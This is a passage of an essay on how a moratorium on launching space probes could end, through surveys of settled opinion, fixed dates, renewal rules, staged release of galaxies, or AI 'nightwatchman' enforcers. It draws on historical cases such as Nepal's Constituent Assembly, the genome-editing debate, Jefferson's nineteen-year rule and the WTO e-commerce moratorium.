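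share who changed = share who met a new argument × share of those people it persuaded.

In the first survey, 80% of respondents have met a new argument and it has persuaded a quarter of them, so 20% have changed their answer. Some decades later, only 0.8% have changed their answer, and the treaty allows launches to begin. The share could have fallen because new arguments persuaded fewer of the people who met them, or because fewer people met new arguments.

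| | Met a serious new argument | Persuaded, of those who met one | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Later survey, settled judgment | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Later survey, entrenchment | 3.2% | 25% | 0.8% |

In the middle row, people keep hearing the best case against their views but have almost always taken it into account already. In the bottom row, they have sorted themselves into camps and hardly ever hear from the other side, although a quarter of them would change their minds if they did. The surveyors cannot distinguish these cases using the survey alone, but they could by presenting randomly chosen panel members with the strongest opposing argument and asking again. About 1% would switch in the middle row and about 25% in the bottom row.

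Even the experiment would miss people who listen politely but can't be persuaded, perhaps because their religion or AI adviser has given them a reply to every argument. The surveyors might identify some of these people by including factual questions with known answers. If someone also refuses to correct wrong answers to those, their firmness on other questions is probably not evidence of settled judgment.

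A treaty would also give people reasons to cheat. If the threshold is 1%, a bloc slightly larger than that could keep the moratorium in force indefinitely by claiming at every survey to have changed its mind, while people in a hurry to launch would hide their doubts.

A long spell without new ideas is weak evidence of completion. In the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, one commenter imagines trying to find the prime factors of a number more than 600 digits long. You quickly find 2 and 7, search for another hundred years without finding anything else, and conclude that you have finished. You haven't, because the number left over has factors too large for you to find. Another participant replies that factorisation has a correct result whatever method you use, and that ethics may not. Ethics also has no equivalent of the fast primality tests that let mathematicians tell that a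 factorisation is incomplete even when they cannot complete it.

Dai thinks humans are bad at philosophy and, despite much evidence, do not realise how bad. He worries that they might well end the deliberation early out of collective overconfidence. People would learn to recognise when reflection is complete only near its end, so any test they write beforehand will reflect the judgment they were hoping to improve.

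### Whether people would converge

In 2018 MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. He has since become more pessimistic. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Moorhouse, gives several reasons why such people might not converge.

People today agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology has supplied them, people will have to decide what to use them for. Someone who values only pleasure might choose a life of undifferentiated bliss, which would seem almost worthless to someone who thinks a good life consists in achieving what one wants. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and slight differences in how they reflect could lead them to very different views as they do more of it.

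Some of today's agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after a long United States government campaign against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Mormons would have passed a convergence test, but this wouldn't have shown that anyone had found a better argument. The pressure could be much stronger during a moratorium, because everyone who wanted to launch would be waiting for the dissenters to agree.

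The essay then considers what would follow from different views of what morality is. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, the correct view may strike most people as alien, and they may refuse to act on it or prefer not to learn it. If there are no such facts, nothing makes people with different starting points converge. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, aiming only at the greatest total happiness, would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. The range of possible experiences is enormous, and shared human preferences provide very little guidance about most of it.

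This is a persuasive case against one very demanding kind of convergence. Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to capture most of the value the future could hold, assuming that only a narrow range of futures would capture it. A moratorium could end with much less agreement. People might agree on what nobody may do with a galaxy even if they never agreed on its best use. Forethought is more hopeful about trade. If a minority, possibly a very small one, came to care about what is truly good, it could bargain with people who cared about other things. An allocation would then be a better end condition than convergence, provided people had first reflected long enough for such a minority to exist.

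In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker (2020) is more sceptical and doubts that a single, objectively best future exists to be found. If it doesn't, no discovery will show that deliberation is complete, and it is hard to see why anyone would stop. MacAskill's argument from proportion makes the problem worse. If 10,000 years is negligible beside a billion, so is the next 10,000, and people could repeat the argument 100,000 times before the billion years had passed.

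The usual answer to such puzzles is that people should go on reflecting as long as the expected benefit of another century of thought exceeds the expected loss from another century of waiting. That gives them a reason to stop without a final answer, and it fits Ord's standard of sufficient confidence. But somebody has to estimate the value of discoveries not yet made, and the estimate will depend on moral views still in dispute. Anyone already sure of what is valuable will expect little from further thought and will want to begin expanding at once.

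### What faster thinking does to the timetable

In MacAskill's example, ten billion people thinking for 10,000 years would do 10¹⁴ person-years of work. Ten billion AI systems, each working a thousand times as fast as a person, could do the same amount in ten years. This is why *For A Deep Reflection* can discuss years of deliberation rather than the millennia earlier writers discussed.

The saving is smaller if part of the work has to happen at human speed. In 2018 MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted them to supply arguments while people made the judgments, at least to begin with. People would then need time to hear the arguments, quarrel over them and get used to the conclusions. If a fraction *h* of a 10,000-year reflection has to run at human speed and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole takes

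10,000 × (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) years.

With *h* at 1% and *s* at 1,000, this comes to about 110 years. Making the AI infinitely fast would save only ten more years. Cutting the human share to 0.1% would reduce the total to about 20 years, so the timetable depends mainly on how much of the thinking people insist on doing themselves.

People may insist on a great deal before they accept that deliberation is complete. Forethought compares the difficulty of conveying conclusions reached after long reflection with that of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that would convince you after a million years of study may not persuade you today, unless you already want to defer to the person you would become. Forethought also expects people to consult AI advisers with different training and personalities, which could make their views diverge faster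 than they otherwise would.

Fast reflection would still greatly help the moratorium, because a ban of twenty years is much easier to negotiate and enforce than one of 10,000, and fewer distant galaxies would become unreachable in that time. But it would be harder to check whether the reflection had finished. The equivalent of thousands of years of argument could take place between one ten-yearly survey and the next, most of it in exchanges between machines that no human had time to follow.

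### Separating deliberation from competition

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes competition from deliberation. Competition, in his sense, includes making money, building infrastructure, campaigning and fighting wars. It pushes people to become whatever wins and to adopt whatever ideas spread best. Deliberation is the process by which people work out what they want and settle their disagreements, and the danger is that competition will decide its outcome.

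A moratorium deals with this by pausing part of the competition until deliberation has finished. Christiano does not dismiss a pause, but he thinks it would be hard to achieve, since it would have to halt any economic development that might give one side an advantage later. His alternative is to let the competition continue while "decoupling" it from deliberation. People would delegate the competing to AI systems they trusted to earn money, provide security and preserve their options. Meanwhile, people would think at their own pace, and once they knew what they wanted, they would tell the systems how to use what they had accumulated.

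If early agreements kept slow thinkers from losing out, people would not all need to finish deliberating at the same time. Christiano's best guess, which he does not hold with much confidence, is that people would reach their conclusions one by one over years or decades under such agreements. He imagined allowing ten years, or perhaps a generation, for deliberation among biological humans, though he conceded that even this might be unrealistic. An enforcer could release each person's share when that person was ready. This would require the shares to be allocated beforehand, and it would not help with decisions that people can only make together, such as whether to ban certain kinds of suffering everywhere.

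Christiano also describes ways in which the separation would be incomplete. Talking to other people is an essential part of deliberation, but it is also an opportunity to manipulate them, and whoever becomes smarter first can manipulate the rest. Two states that do not yet know which of them will be stronger also have good reason to promise each other fair treatment. But if they deliberate slowly while their AI systems compete quickly, they may find out who has won before they finish bargaining, and the winner would no longer need the promise. A moratorium on launches would stop either state from pulling ahead by seizing other stars, but not from pulling ahead at home.

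### Whether isolation makes people think worse

Christiano worries about the end of competition as well as the harm it does. Communities with hopeless habits of thought tend to lose ground to more sensible ones, and a world that guaranteed everyone's position would remove this check. A critic of the long reflection centred an argument on this concern in 2022.

The critic first claims that people think more accurately when they suffer for their mistakes. A tribe that believes foolish things about animals goes hungry, an army that misjudges its enemy loses, and a firm that misunderstands its customers goes bankrupt. Without such penalties, ideas spread because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good or help to punish dissenters. The critic thinks universities, where careers depend on colleagues' opinions, are more vulnerable to this than businesses, which lose money when they are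 wrong. The critic expects a society that stopped growing to be worse still, because one person's gain would be another's loss. People would compete by arguing that they deserved more, and moral philosophy would become propaganda for conclusions chosen in advance. The critic's example is Japan, which largely closed itself to foreigners from the 1630s to the 1850s and, as far as the critic knows, produced no great intellectual advance in that time.

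One could reply that war and commerce teach people facts about the world, whereas the long reflection is about values. The critic answers that the two are connected, since nobody could understand the value of freedom without knowing what people do with it. The critic adds that practical work trains habits of careful reasoning that philosophers then use. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* similarly notes that each step in a long argument may contain an error. If every step is 99% likely to be sound, a 100-step argument has only about a 37% chance of being sound throughout. The commenter concludes that people have to try things out, in ethics as much as anywhere else.

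MacAskill's plan includes some experiments of this kind. He wants a variety of societies with fairly free movement between them, so that people can show which ones they prefer by moving. The critic accepts that this is good evidence but notes that a pleasant society may be living off its neighbours. MacAskill also wants to stop any one culture from becoming powerful enough to conquer the others, possibly by capping countries' populations. A popular country that had reached its cap would have to turn migrants away.

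The critic objects to a period of reflection that also restricts economic growth, and concedes that the proposal may not require this restriction. A moratorium on expansion doesn't require it. The solar system would stay open to commerce, science and experiments in living unless a separate rule restricted those too. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power. If that grew by 3% a year, it would take about a thousand years to reach the total output of the Sun. At 30% a year, which superintelligence might make possible, it would take a little under 120. The stagnation argument is therefore weak against a wait of a few decades, but serious against a wait of 10,000 years, because the solar system would have filled up long before the wait ended.

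Success in competition is also poor evidence of being morally right. Slave-owning empires flourished for centuries, and their victories did not show that slavery was right. Christiano suggests keeping the kinds of rivalry that do little harm, such as states competing to be good places to live. That would preserve some of the discipline of competition without giving anyone a reason to race to expand into space.

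### Nepal's first Constituent Assembly

No society has tried a long reflection, but some have set up a body to settle fundamental questions and made other decisions wait for it. Nepal did so after a ten-year civil war that ended in 2006. In April 2008, voters elected a Constituent Assembly of 601 members, which had two years to write a constitution. The assembly abolished the monarchy at its first sitting, by 560 votes to 4.

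Nepal's interim constitution allowed the Assembly a six-month extension only if a state of emergency had interrupted its work. In May 2010, with no constitution ready, the members amended that rule and gave themselves another year. They then added three months, three more, and six more. In November 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that this fourth extension had to be the last. The Assembly missed that deadline too, and in May 2012 the prime minister announced its dissolution and called new elections. Because the Assembly had also served as the legislature, Nepal went without a parliament for more than a year and a half.

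The members had agreed on most of the text, and an observer with a list of key questions would have marked nearly all of them as answered. The main unresolved question was how to divide the country into provinces, and in particular whether the boundaries should follow ethnic identity. Much of the rest depended on the answer. A list of questions can look almost complete when there has been little progress on the hardest one, on which the others depend.

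Nepal's second Constituent Assembly produced a constitution in September 2015. Earthquakes that spring had killed almost 9,000 people, which put the largest parties under pressure to show that they could govern, and they made a deal in June. The final vote was 507 to 25. Several parties from the southern plains boycotted it, and more than 40 people died in protests over the new provincial boundaries. Deliberation ended because most of the participants decided to go ahead without the others, and none of the stopping tests describes that outcome.

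The Assembly's members were there to bargain, and nobody thought there was a correct number of provinces to discover. They also had personal reasons to prolong the process, since they kept their seats and salaries until it ended. Participants in a long reflection might be more high-minded, but they would surely include states with claims to the universe, and every finding about what is valuable would favour some of those claims over others. If the participants could also extend their own deadline, they would face much the same temptations as Nepal's politicians, with far more at stake.

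### Consensus on heritable genome editing

In December 2015 an international summit in Washington considered whether doctors should ever edit the genes of human embryos that would go on to be born. Such changes pass to all later generations, so here too the worry was doing something irreversible too early. The organisers stated that it would be irresponsible to proceed until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy, and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

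Nobody specified how broad the consensus had to be, which society had to reach it, or who would announce that it had. Within fourteen months, a committee of the United States National Academies had published different criteria, which would allow clinical trials for serious diseases under strict oversight. The criteria called for continuing public participation but did not require consensus, which may never come even if an organiser arranges for the public to take part.

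In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Neither of the 2015 conditions had been met. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years, but it could not undo the births, just as a court on Earth could not recall a probe.

The following March, a group of prominent scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a moratorium of fixed length, perhaps five years. Afterwards each country could decide for itself, if it gave public notice, explained its reasons and judged that its own society broadly agreed. Under this proposal it was at least clear whose consensus counted, and that a government would judge whether it had been reached. But one country could also have gone ahead while others were still arguing. That is tolerable for a medical treatment, which mostly affects the people of the country that permits it, but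 a country that sent out self-copying probes would be deciding for everyone.

The summit's successor in 2023 still found heritable editing unacceptable "at this time". Nobody had organised anything like a worldwide deliberation in the meantime, so the case tells us more about what happens when a condition is left undefined than about whether people could have agreed. In May 2025, after a decade of waiting for a consensus that nobody knew how to recognise, professional bodies in cell and gene therapy called for an international moratorium with a fixed length of ten years.

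## Ending the moratorium on a date or in stages

A ban of fixed length, like the ten-year ban the gene therapy bodies wanted, ends without anyone having to announce that it has succeeded. The enforcer only needs to know the date, and nobody can prolong the ban by refusing to sign a treaty or by feigning doubt. Lawyers use the term "sunset clause" for a provision that ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it.

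A sunset clause can also make a ban easier to accept. A government that suspects the moratorium is a mistake risks only a twenty-year delay by signing, whereas a permanent ban could deny it everything beyond the solar system. The government can also sign without conceding anything about who should own what after the moratorium ends.

### Years or computation

MacAskill recommends such clauses for much more than space. In his Forethought essay, he worries that people could use advanced AI to make commitments that bind their successors indefinitely. He proposes "explicitly temporary commitments", under which any major new law or institution would lapse after some period unless legislators reauthorised it. The period could be 20 years, or the time the world takes to do a set amount of computation. He thinks this approach suits questions that nobody is yet wise enough to answer, including what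 rights AI systems should have and how people should use the resources of space.

The choice of clock matters because digital minds running 100 times faster than human brains would live through 2,000 years during a twenty-year ban. By the end, the treaty's drafters would seem as remote to them as the subjects of the Roman emperor Tiberius seem to us.

A deadline measured in computation would arrive sooner if thinking sped up. Suppose a treaty expires once the world has done as much computing as it would do in twenty years at its present rate. If the rate doubles every year, the treaty lasts about 3.9 years, and if it doubles every six months, about 2.4 years.

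Computation is a crude measure of thought, though. A data centre rendering films would advance the clock as fast as one running digital philosophers, and anyone impatient to launch could speed it up by running chips on useless work. Inspectors would also have to measure the world's computing, but that may be the easier problem. *Introducing Plan A*, whose AI treaty also depends on tracking chips, estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them, and missing the rest would barely affect the clock.

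A moratorium meant to give everyone time to think could require both a set number of years and a set amount of computation, and end once both had passed. The time requirement would protect people who think at human speed. The computation requirement would matter only if progress in computing stalled, and then most claimants would probably be unable to launch anyway.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

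MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson, who worked out a maximum lifetime for laws while he was the American minister in Paris. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the earth and enjoy what it produces but may not burden the generations that follow.

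Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for one. Real births and deaths happen continuously, so he replaced this shrinking term with a constant one, which lasts until most of the adults alive at the start have died. To find its length, he used the naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people had died. A society with that many births a year and those lifespans would always contain 348,417 people over 21. Half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years. He concluded that enforcing a constitution or a law for longer than that would be "an act of force, and not of right".

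The figure depends on how quickly people die. If medicine ended ageing, as Alexander expects in *Introducing Plan A*, most of the signatories might never die and Jefferson's term would never run out. One could keep the principle by ending the term when people who had no say in a law outnumber those who did. That would take about 70 years in a population without deaths that grows by 1% a year, and one year in a population of digital minds that doubles every year.

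Jefferson's principle also limits what may follow the moratorium. He thought that perpetual grants of land to the church and to noble families did not bind later generations, because the governments that made them had no right to give so much away. By the same reasoning, a permanent title to a galaxy would lapse after 19 years, when the owner's probe would have travelled less than 19 light years. The letter therefore supports a moratorium that expires, but not a permanent division of the universe afterwards.

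Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that factions, bribery and unequal representation make repeal much harder than it sounds. Supporters of a permanent law can keep it just by blocking repeal, but if the law expires, they have to win a new vote.

Replying the following February in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison warned that if property laws lapsed every 19 years, people who wanted to restore the old arrangement would fight those who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as the deadline neared, and the uncertainty would favour the shrewdest and most enterprising. Madison preferred to presume consent to an old law wherever nobody openly dissented.

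Jefferson later proposed a milder approach. In 1816, he wanted constitutions to provide an opportunity for revision every nineteen or twenty years, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Thomas Jefferson and Dangers Past*.

### Intelsat's interim agreements

The founders of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, scheduled a revision of this kind in its charter. In 1964 the United States had a long technical lead and wanted a deal quickly. It got 60.1% of the votes, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5% however many countries joined later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that, in return, the United States committed to negotiating definitive terms later. The Americans expected those terms to suit them less well. The European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia could accept American control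 because they knew when they could renegotiate it.

Delegates met in February 1969, hoping to have new terms in force by the start of 1970. They needed two more conferences, a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia, and a working group that met throughout 1970. The text they agreed on in May 1971 took effect in February 1973. It capped the American share of the vote at 40% and took management of the system away from the American company running it.

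Missing the target by three years did little harm, because the interim terms stayed in force and the satellites kept working. At the final conference, a two-thirds majority could change the disputed parts of the text, so no single country could delay the rest.

A moratorium could copy both features. The ban would continue while governments renegotiated it, and two-thirds of them could settle what remained in dispute. But the date would then start a negotiation without guaranteeing an end to the ban. Intelsat's members all wanted a working satellite network, so they would all have lost if the talks had failed, whereas some parties to a moratorium might welcome failure.

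### What people do as the date approaches

A fixed end date doesn't depend on whether the world is ready. Twenty years might be much too short to decide how to treat digital minds, or much longer than necessary. This matters less if governments can renew the ban, because the date then only has to be a reasonable time to reconsider it.

A less arbitrary way to choose the length is to estimate how long the agreement would last. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander argues that the United States and China should get what they want from an AI treaty within a decade or two, because arms control agreements tend to collapse. One of his examples is New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. If a moratorium had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 36% chance of lasting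 20 years and an 8% chance of lasting 50. A moratorium with a 100-year term would almost certainly collapse before the term ended.

That reasoning is about agreements that depend on governments' goodwill. Alexander thinks that once trustworthy AI systems control the most dangerous weapons, delay becomes so much safer that people could wait until 2100 for superintelligence if those systems advised it. A night watchman might make a long moratorium safer in the same way.

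A known date also lets everyone prepare. If launchers take five years to build, the race to build them starts in year fifteen of a twenty-year ban, or in year twelve if anyone fears that a rival will start early. The shrewd and enterprising people Madison described would have their launchers aimed at the best galaxies by the time the ban ended. Banning launcher construction would be difficult, because ships that haul ore around the solar system need much of the same equipment.

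Drafters could respond by making the date unpredictable. Suppose a public lottery each January had a 5% chance of ending the ban. The ban would last twenty years on average, and nobody could time a build-up to match its end. But it might end after a single year, so nervous governments would keep launchers constantly ready. It would be better for the ban's expiry to trigger something other than a free-for-all. If every galaxy then went to an owner drawn by lot, nobody would gain one by arriving first. Governments would bargain hard over that fallback at the outset.

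The opposite worry is that governments will keep renewing the ban out of habit and it will never end. The United States Congress put expiry dates on sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006.

Whether the moratorium survives a renewal vote depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose ten parties each independently have a 5% chance of opposing renewal at each vote. The moratorium then has about a 60% chance of being renewed each time if the vote must be unanimous, and a 99.9% chance if seven votes are enough.

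### Arctic fishing and tariffs on downloads

The agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean uses a mild form of the unanimous rule. Nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, signed it with the European Union in 2018, promising to keep commercial fishing out of an area of high seas about the size of the Mediterranean until there were rules to manage it. The agreement took effect in June 2021 and runs for sixteen years, until 2037. After that it continues for five years at a time unless a party objects, so silence counts as consent, much as Madison recommended. The parties also committed to using the time for joint research on what lives there and whether anyone could fish it sustainably.

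The ban has held so far, but nobody has had much reason to break it, because ice covers most of the area for most of the year and no commercial fishery existed there before the ban. A harder test will come if valuable fish move north before 2037, when a single objection would end the ban for all ten parties. Giving each party that power does little harm, since any of them can withdraw on six months' notice anyway. Parties could not withdraw from a moratorium with an effective enforcer, so the right to object at renewal would matter far more, and the party with the most launchers would be the most likely to use it.

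In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, which now include downloads, streaming and software. The promise would lapse unless they renewed it. They meant it to be temporary, as the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial* notes, but they kept renewing it for more than a quarter of a century. It cost them almost nothing in 1998, but as films, music and books moved online, some developing countries complained that they were losing more and more tariff revenue.

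In March 2024, WTO members extended their moratorium on e-commerce tariffs until their next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, according to Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*. The conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in the last week of March 2026 and ended without a renewal. Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) attributes the failure to a dispute over how long the extension should last. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) blamed Brazil and Turkey, saying in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) that the other 164 members had agreed to an extension until the end of 2030. A campaigner quoted by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives blamed the United States for holding out for a longer extension. Members had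 also linked the renewal to a plan for reforming the WTO, and Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* reports that the reform talks stalled too. A rule that needs constant renewal gives people regular chances to make their support conditional on something else.

The chair of the conference said that they had run out of time. Under the WTO's rule, this ended the ban, even though, according to the United States, all but two members were willing to extend it for almost five years. The Arctic rule would have kept the ban in force.

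By mid-May no member had imposed a duty, and nineteen had promised one another not to, according to Omnitrans' *Nineteen WTO members reach deal not to impose duties on e-commerce* (2026). Kanth reported in *WTO* (2026) that the wider membership was still deadlocked at the start of September, and that the United States and its allies were promoting a joint statement among willing members.

This kind of failure is easier to reverse with tariffs. A government can impose a duty one year and remove it the next, and nineteen countries can keep duties off the trade among themselves whatever the others do. A group of nineteen could not maintain an expansion moratorium in the same way, because one outsider's probes could take the galaxies the group was leaving alone. The first launch might come within hours of the moratorium's expiry.

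A moratorium therefore needs a renewal rule that prevents a lone objector or an overcrowded agenda from ending the ban by accident. The ban could stay in force until the parties had voted on renewal, with a larger majority required each time: half for the first renewal, two-thirds for the second and nine-tenths after that. Renewal would be easy at first, while the questions were new, and become difficult by the time governments had had sixty years to answer them.

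### Opening the universe in stages

If the moratorium's expiry opens all the resources at once, each renewal becomes a crisis. Staged release lowers the stakes by opening one share, or tranche, at a time. The space supplement to *AI 2040* raises the idea of distributing 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. Even if the first round were badly designed, 90% would remain untouched. People born later would still have something to decide, and nobody could win more than a tenth of the resources by preparing for one date.

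If each tranche opened ten times as far in the future as the one before, the tenth would open ten billion years from now. By then, the expansion of space will have made most of the galaxies now within reach unreachable. Such a schedule makes sense only if the early tranches contain the galaxies that will become unreachable soonest and the late ones contain those nearby.

The critic who compared the scenario's tradeable claims to Russian vouchers suggested the opposite order. People would first allocate everything within 1,000 light years, even if existing wealth influenced the result. They would then allocate each further shell, 1,000 light years deep, through a later competition or civic process. Between rounds, they could correct faults in the procedure.

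A first round that went badly would affect very little of the total. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so if matter were evenly spread and the shells were equally thick, the *n*th shell would hold *n*³ − (*n* − 1)³ times as much as the first. The first three shells would hold 1, 7 and 19 units, so the second and third rounds would cover 26 of the 27 units.

The Milky Way, however, is a disc about 100,000 light years across, and most of its stars lie in a layer only a couple of thousand light years thick. Once a shell is wider than that layer, it takes in little more than a ring of the disc, and the ring grows much more slowly than the whole shell does.

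| Shell | Distance in light years | Contents if space is evenly filled | Contents in a thin, even disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0–1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1,000–2,000 | 7 | 3 |
| 3rd | 2,000–3,000 | 19 | 5 |
| 10th | 9,000–10,000 | 271 | 19 |

After ten rounds, the first shell would account for a thousandth of everything distributed if space were evenly filled, and a hundredth in the disc. Most would still remain for later rounds, but the rounds would be very unequal. The Sun lies about 26,000 light years from the centre of the Galaxy, so shells around the 26th would cut through its crowded middle, and those beyond about the 76th would lie outside the disc. More than two thousand rounds would then pass with little to distribute except small satellite galaxies, until the shells reached Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. The cubic pattern returns only over hundreds of millions of light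 years, a scale on which galaxies are spread fairly evenly.

Shells have an advantage over dates. No probe can cross the first shell in less than a thousand years, so keeping the second closed for that long delays hardly anyone. But the delays add up for distant galaxies, because covering the reachable universe this way would take about 16 million rounds. If a wave of probes lost fifty years at each boundary while settlers built new launchers, the stops would add 800 million years to the journey. Doubling the outer radius each time would cover the same distance in 24 further rounds and add only 1,200 years. In evenly filled space, though, each new round would open up seven times as much as all the earlier ones together.

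Staging also gives people time to prepare for the next round. The critic concedes that early winners could use their gains to improve their chances in later rounds, and that the rules would have to adjust for this. To stop people from copying themselves to gain more claims, the critic would count all of a person's clones as one claimant, which works only if somebody can identify the clones.

Somebody also has to guard the boundaries. An order from Earth would take a thousand years to reach a settlement at the edge of the first shell, so the settlement would need its own enforcer. Forethought's plan for a nightwatchman on every probe would supply one. Under an optional sunset clause, the enforcers could switch themselves off once settlers had occupied every reachable star system and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one galaxy could not then spread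 to the rest, but there would be no enforcers left to stop cruelty within a galaxy.

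## Letting expansion begin while questions stay open

The end conditions considered so far would keep probes at home until people reach an agreement, finish thinking or reach a set date. Some writers would let the probes leave sooner, and a few see no need for a moratorium. Forethought would accept one, but would lift it once every probe carried an AI able to enforce a short set of rules wherever the probe landed.

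### Expansion without a moratorium

The critic who argued in 2022 that isolation makes people think worse concluded that people should reflect while the economy grows and settlers spread between galaxies, not beforehand. The critic also raised the possibility that moral progress is impossible, in which case a society that waited for it would gain nothing, while one that expanded would at least make physical progress. Like the stagnation argument, this is a weak objection to a wait of a few decades.

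In the comments on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the commenter who cited the Treaty of Tordesillas thought the ban was unnecessary, but others feared its enforcer more than a race to claim space. One pointed out that the enforcer would have to limit access to space, monitor AI training, hold a monopoly on force and watch everyone closely enough to foresee a revolt. The commenter found this alarmingly close to global authoritarianism. Another called the plan a form of mass disempowerment and struggled to believe in an AI that was "in charge of the world, but also really chill".

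The commenter who feared authoritarianism was more open to having several night watchmen with separate territories. People could move to whichever suited them, and some watchmen might let settlers leave for space. This arrangement would work for most laws but not for a ban on probes, which fails if even one territory allows launches. If ten watchmen each had an independent 10% chance of allowing launches, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did.

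Other people fear expansion so much that no end condition would satisfy them. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) discusses a paper by Phil Torres, who argued that settling space could well lead to catastrophic wars between civilisations, and that the longer people delayed it, the better. Hobbes thought that without a government strong enough to keep order, everyone would be at war with everyone else. Forethought shares the worry but proposes sending such a government with the settlers.

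### The vulnerable universe

One reckless settlement could endanger all the others. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) argues that this danger grows with the number of settlements. Spreading out protects a civilisation against local disasters such as asteroid impacts, but if a disaster can spread between stars, every new settlement is another place where somebody might start one. Stone's sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, quotes Toby Ord's calculation that 100 billion settled star systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century.

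Vacuum decay is the most discussed example. Empty space may be stable only against small disturbances, like a ball in a dip partway down a hill. A strong enough disturbance would create a bubble of a lower-energy state, which would grow at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If each settlement has a one-in-a-billion chance of ever triggering this, about 100 out of 100 billion settlements would do so, and the chance that none would is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

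This arithmetic applies only if triggering vacuum decay is physically possible, as Forethought acknowledges in a footnote. If it isn't, even 100 billion reckless settlements pose no such risk. Damon Binder's *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it deliberately at about 25%. That combines a 10% chance that it is possible through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, with a 16% chance that it is possible through the still unknown physics of quantum gravity.

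*Vacuum Decay*, a survey of 20 physicists, produced lower figures. On average they gave a 46% chance that the vacuum is only temporarily stable and, if so, a 19% chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could set off its decay. They were sharply split on the second question, with eleven thinking it impossible to trigger decay and five putting the chance at 90% or more. Some of the eleven reasoned that any experiment people could run would already have happened naturally. Binder has a partial answer. Cosmic rays have collided in pairs at enormous energies without destroying anything, so such collisions are safe. But a civilisation might be able to make a vast number of particles converge in a precise pattern, which has never happened naturally.

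People would want to know all this before they launched, because an enforcer has to know what to look for. Forethought expects them to have learned it by then, and suggests waiting until technology is close to its limits. But some of the physics may be impossible to test from home. An accelerator built with existing methods that could give a single particle the energy at which quantum gravity matters would be only somewhat shorter than the radius of the Milky Way. Theory would have to settle what experiments could not. If it failed to, a moratorium that waited for the answer would have the same problem as one that waited for moral philosophy.

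If star systems are easy to defend, a tyrant could cause suffering on an astronomical scale without any exotic physics, behind defences that nobody else could breach. Such a tyrant might never threaten the neighbours. But among billions of settlements with diverging cultures, it seems far more likely that one would turn cruel than that one would build a galaxy-sized accelerator.

### How a nightwatchman would run a colony

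Punishing offenders from a distance would not work, because neighbouring galaxies might not hear of a crime for millions of years and would then have little reason to spend resources on an expedition. Forethought therefore wants an enforcer in every settled star system to prevent crimes. The enforcer would apply three rules: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. Settlers could otherwise govern themselves as they like.

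The nightwatchman would take control as soon as the probe began to build, and would remain strong enough to defeat anyone else in the system. It would monitor industrial growth and the creation of new superintelligences, which would have to share its aims or be unable to interfere with it. It would let the settlers launch their own probes only if each carried a copy of the nightwatchman and the launch complied with any rules against racing. The code would then spread as fast as the settlers did. Forethought warns against sending probes first and enforcers later, because settlers with a head start might outrun or overpower the enforcers.

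Some craft could travel while questions stay open, because a slow probe, or one that could not copy itself, would pose no threat. Forethought does not know how capable a probe has to be before it becomes dangerous, so somebody would have to set that threshold too.

The nightwatchmen could also enforce contracts. Forethought imagines a deal between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl will devote some of his computers to producing pure pleasure, which Andy values, and in return Andy will run copies of Earl. From a distance, these two uses of a computer look much alike. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep his own side of the bargain for over two million years before he finds out. A nightwatchman at each end could check. Forethought tentatively adds that nightwatchmen might collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research and defence against aliens. Each extra duty makes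 the system more useful but takes it further from the short code that was supposed to make it acceptable.

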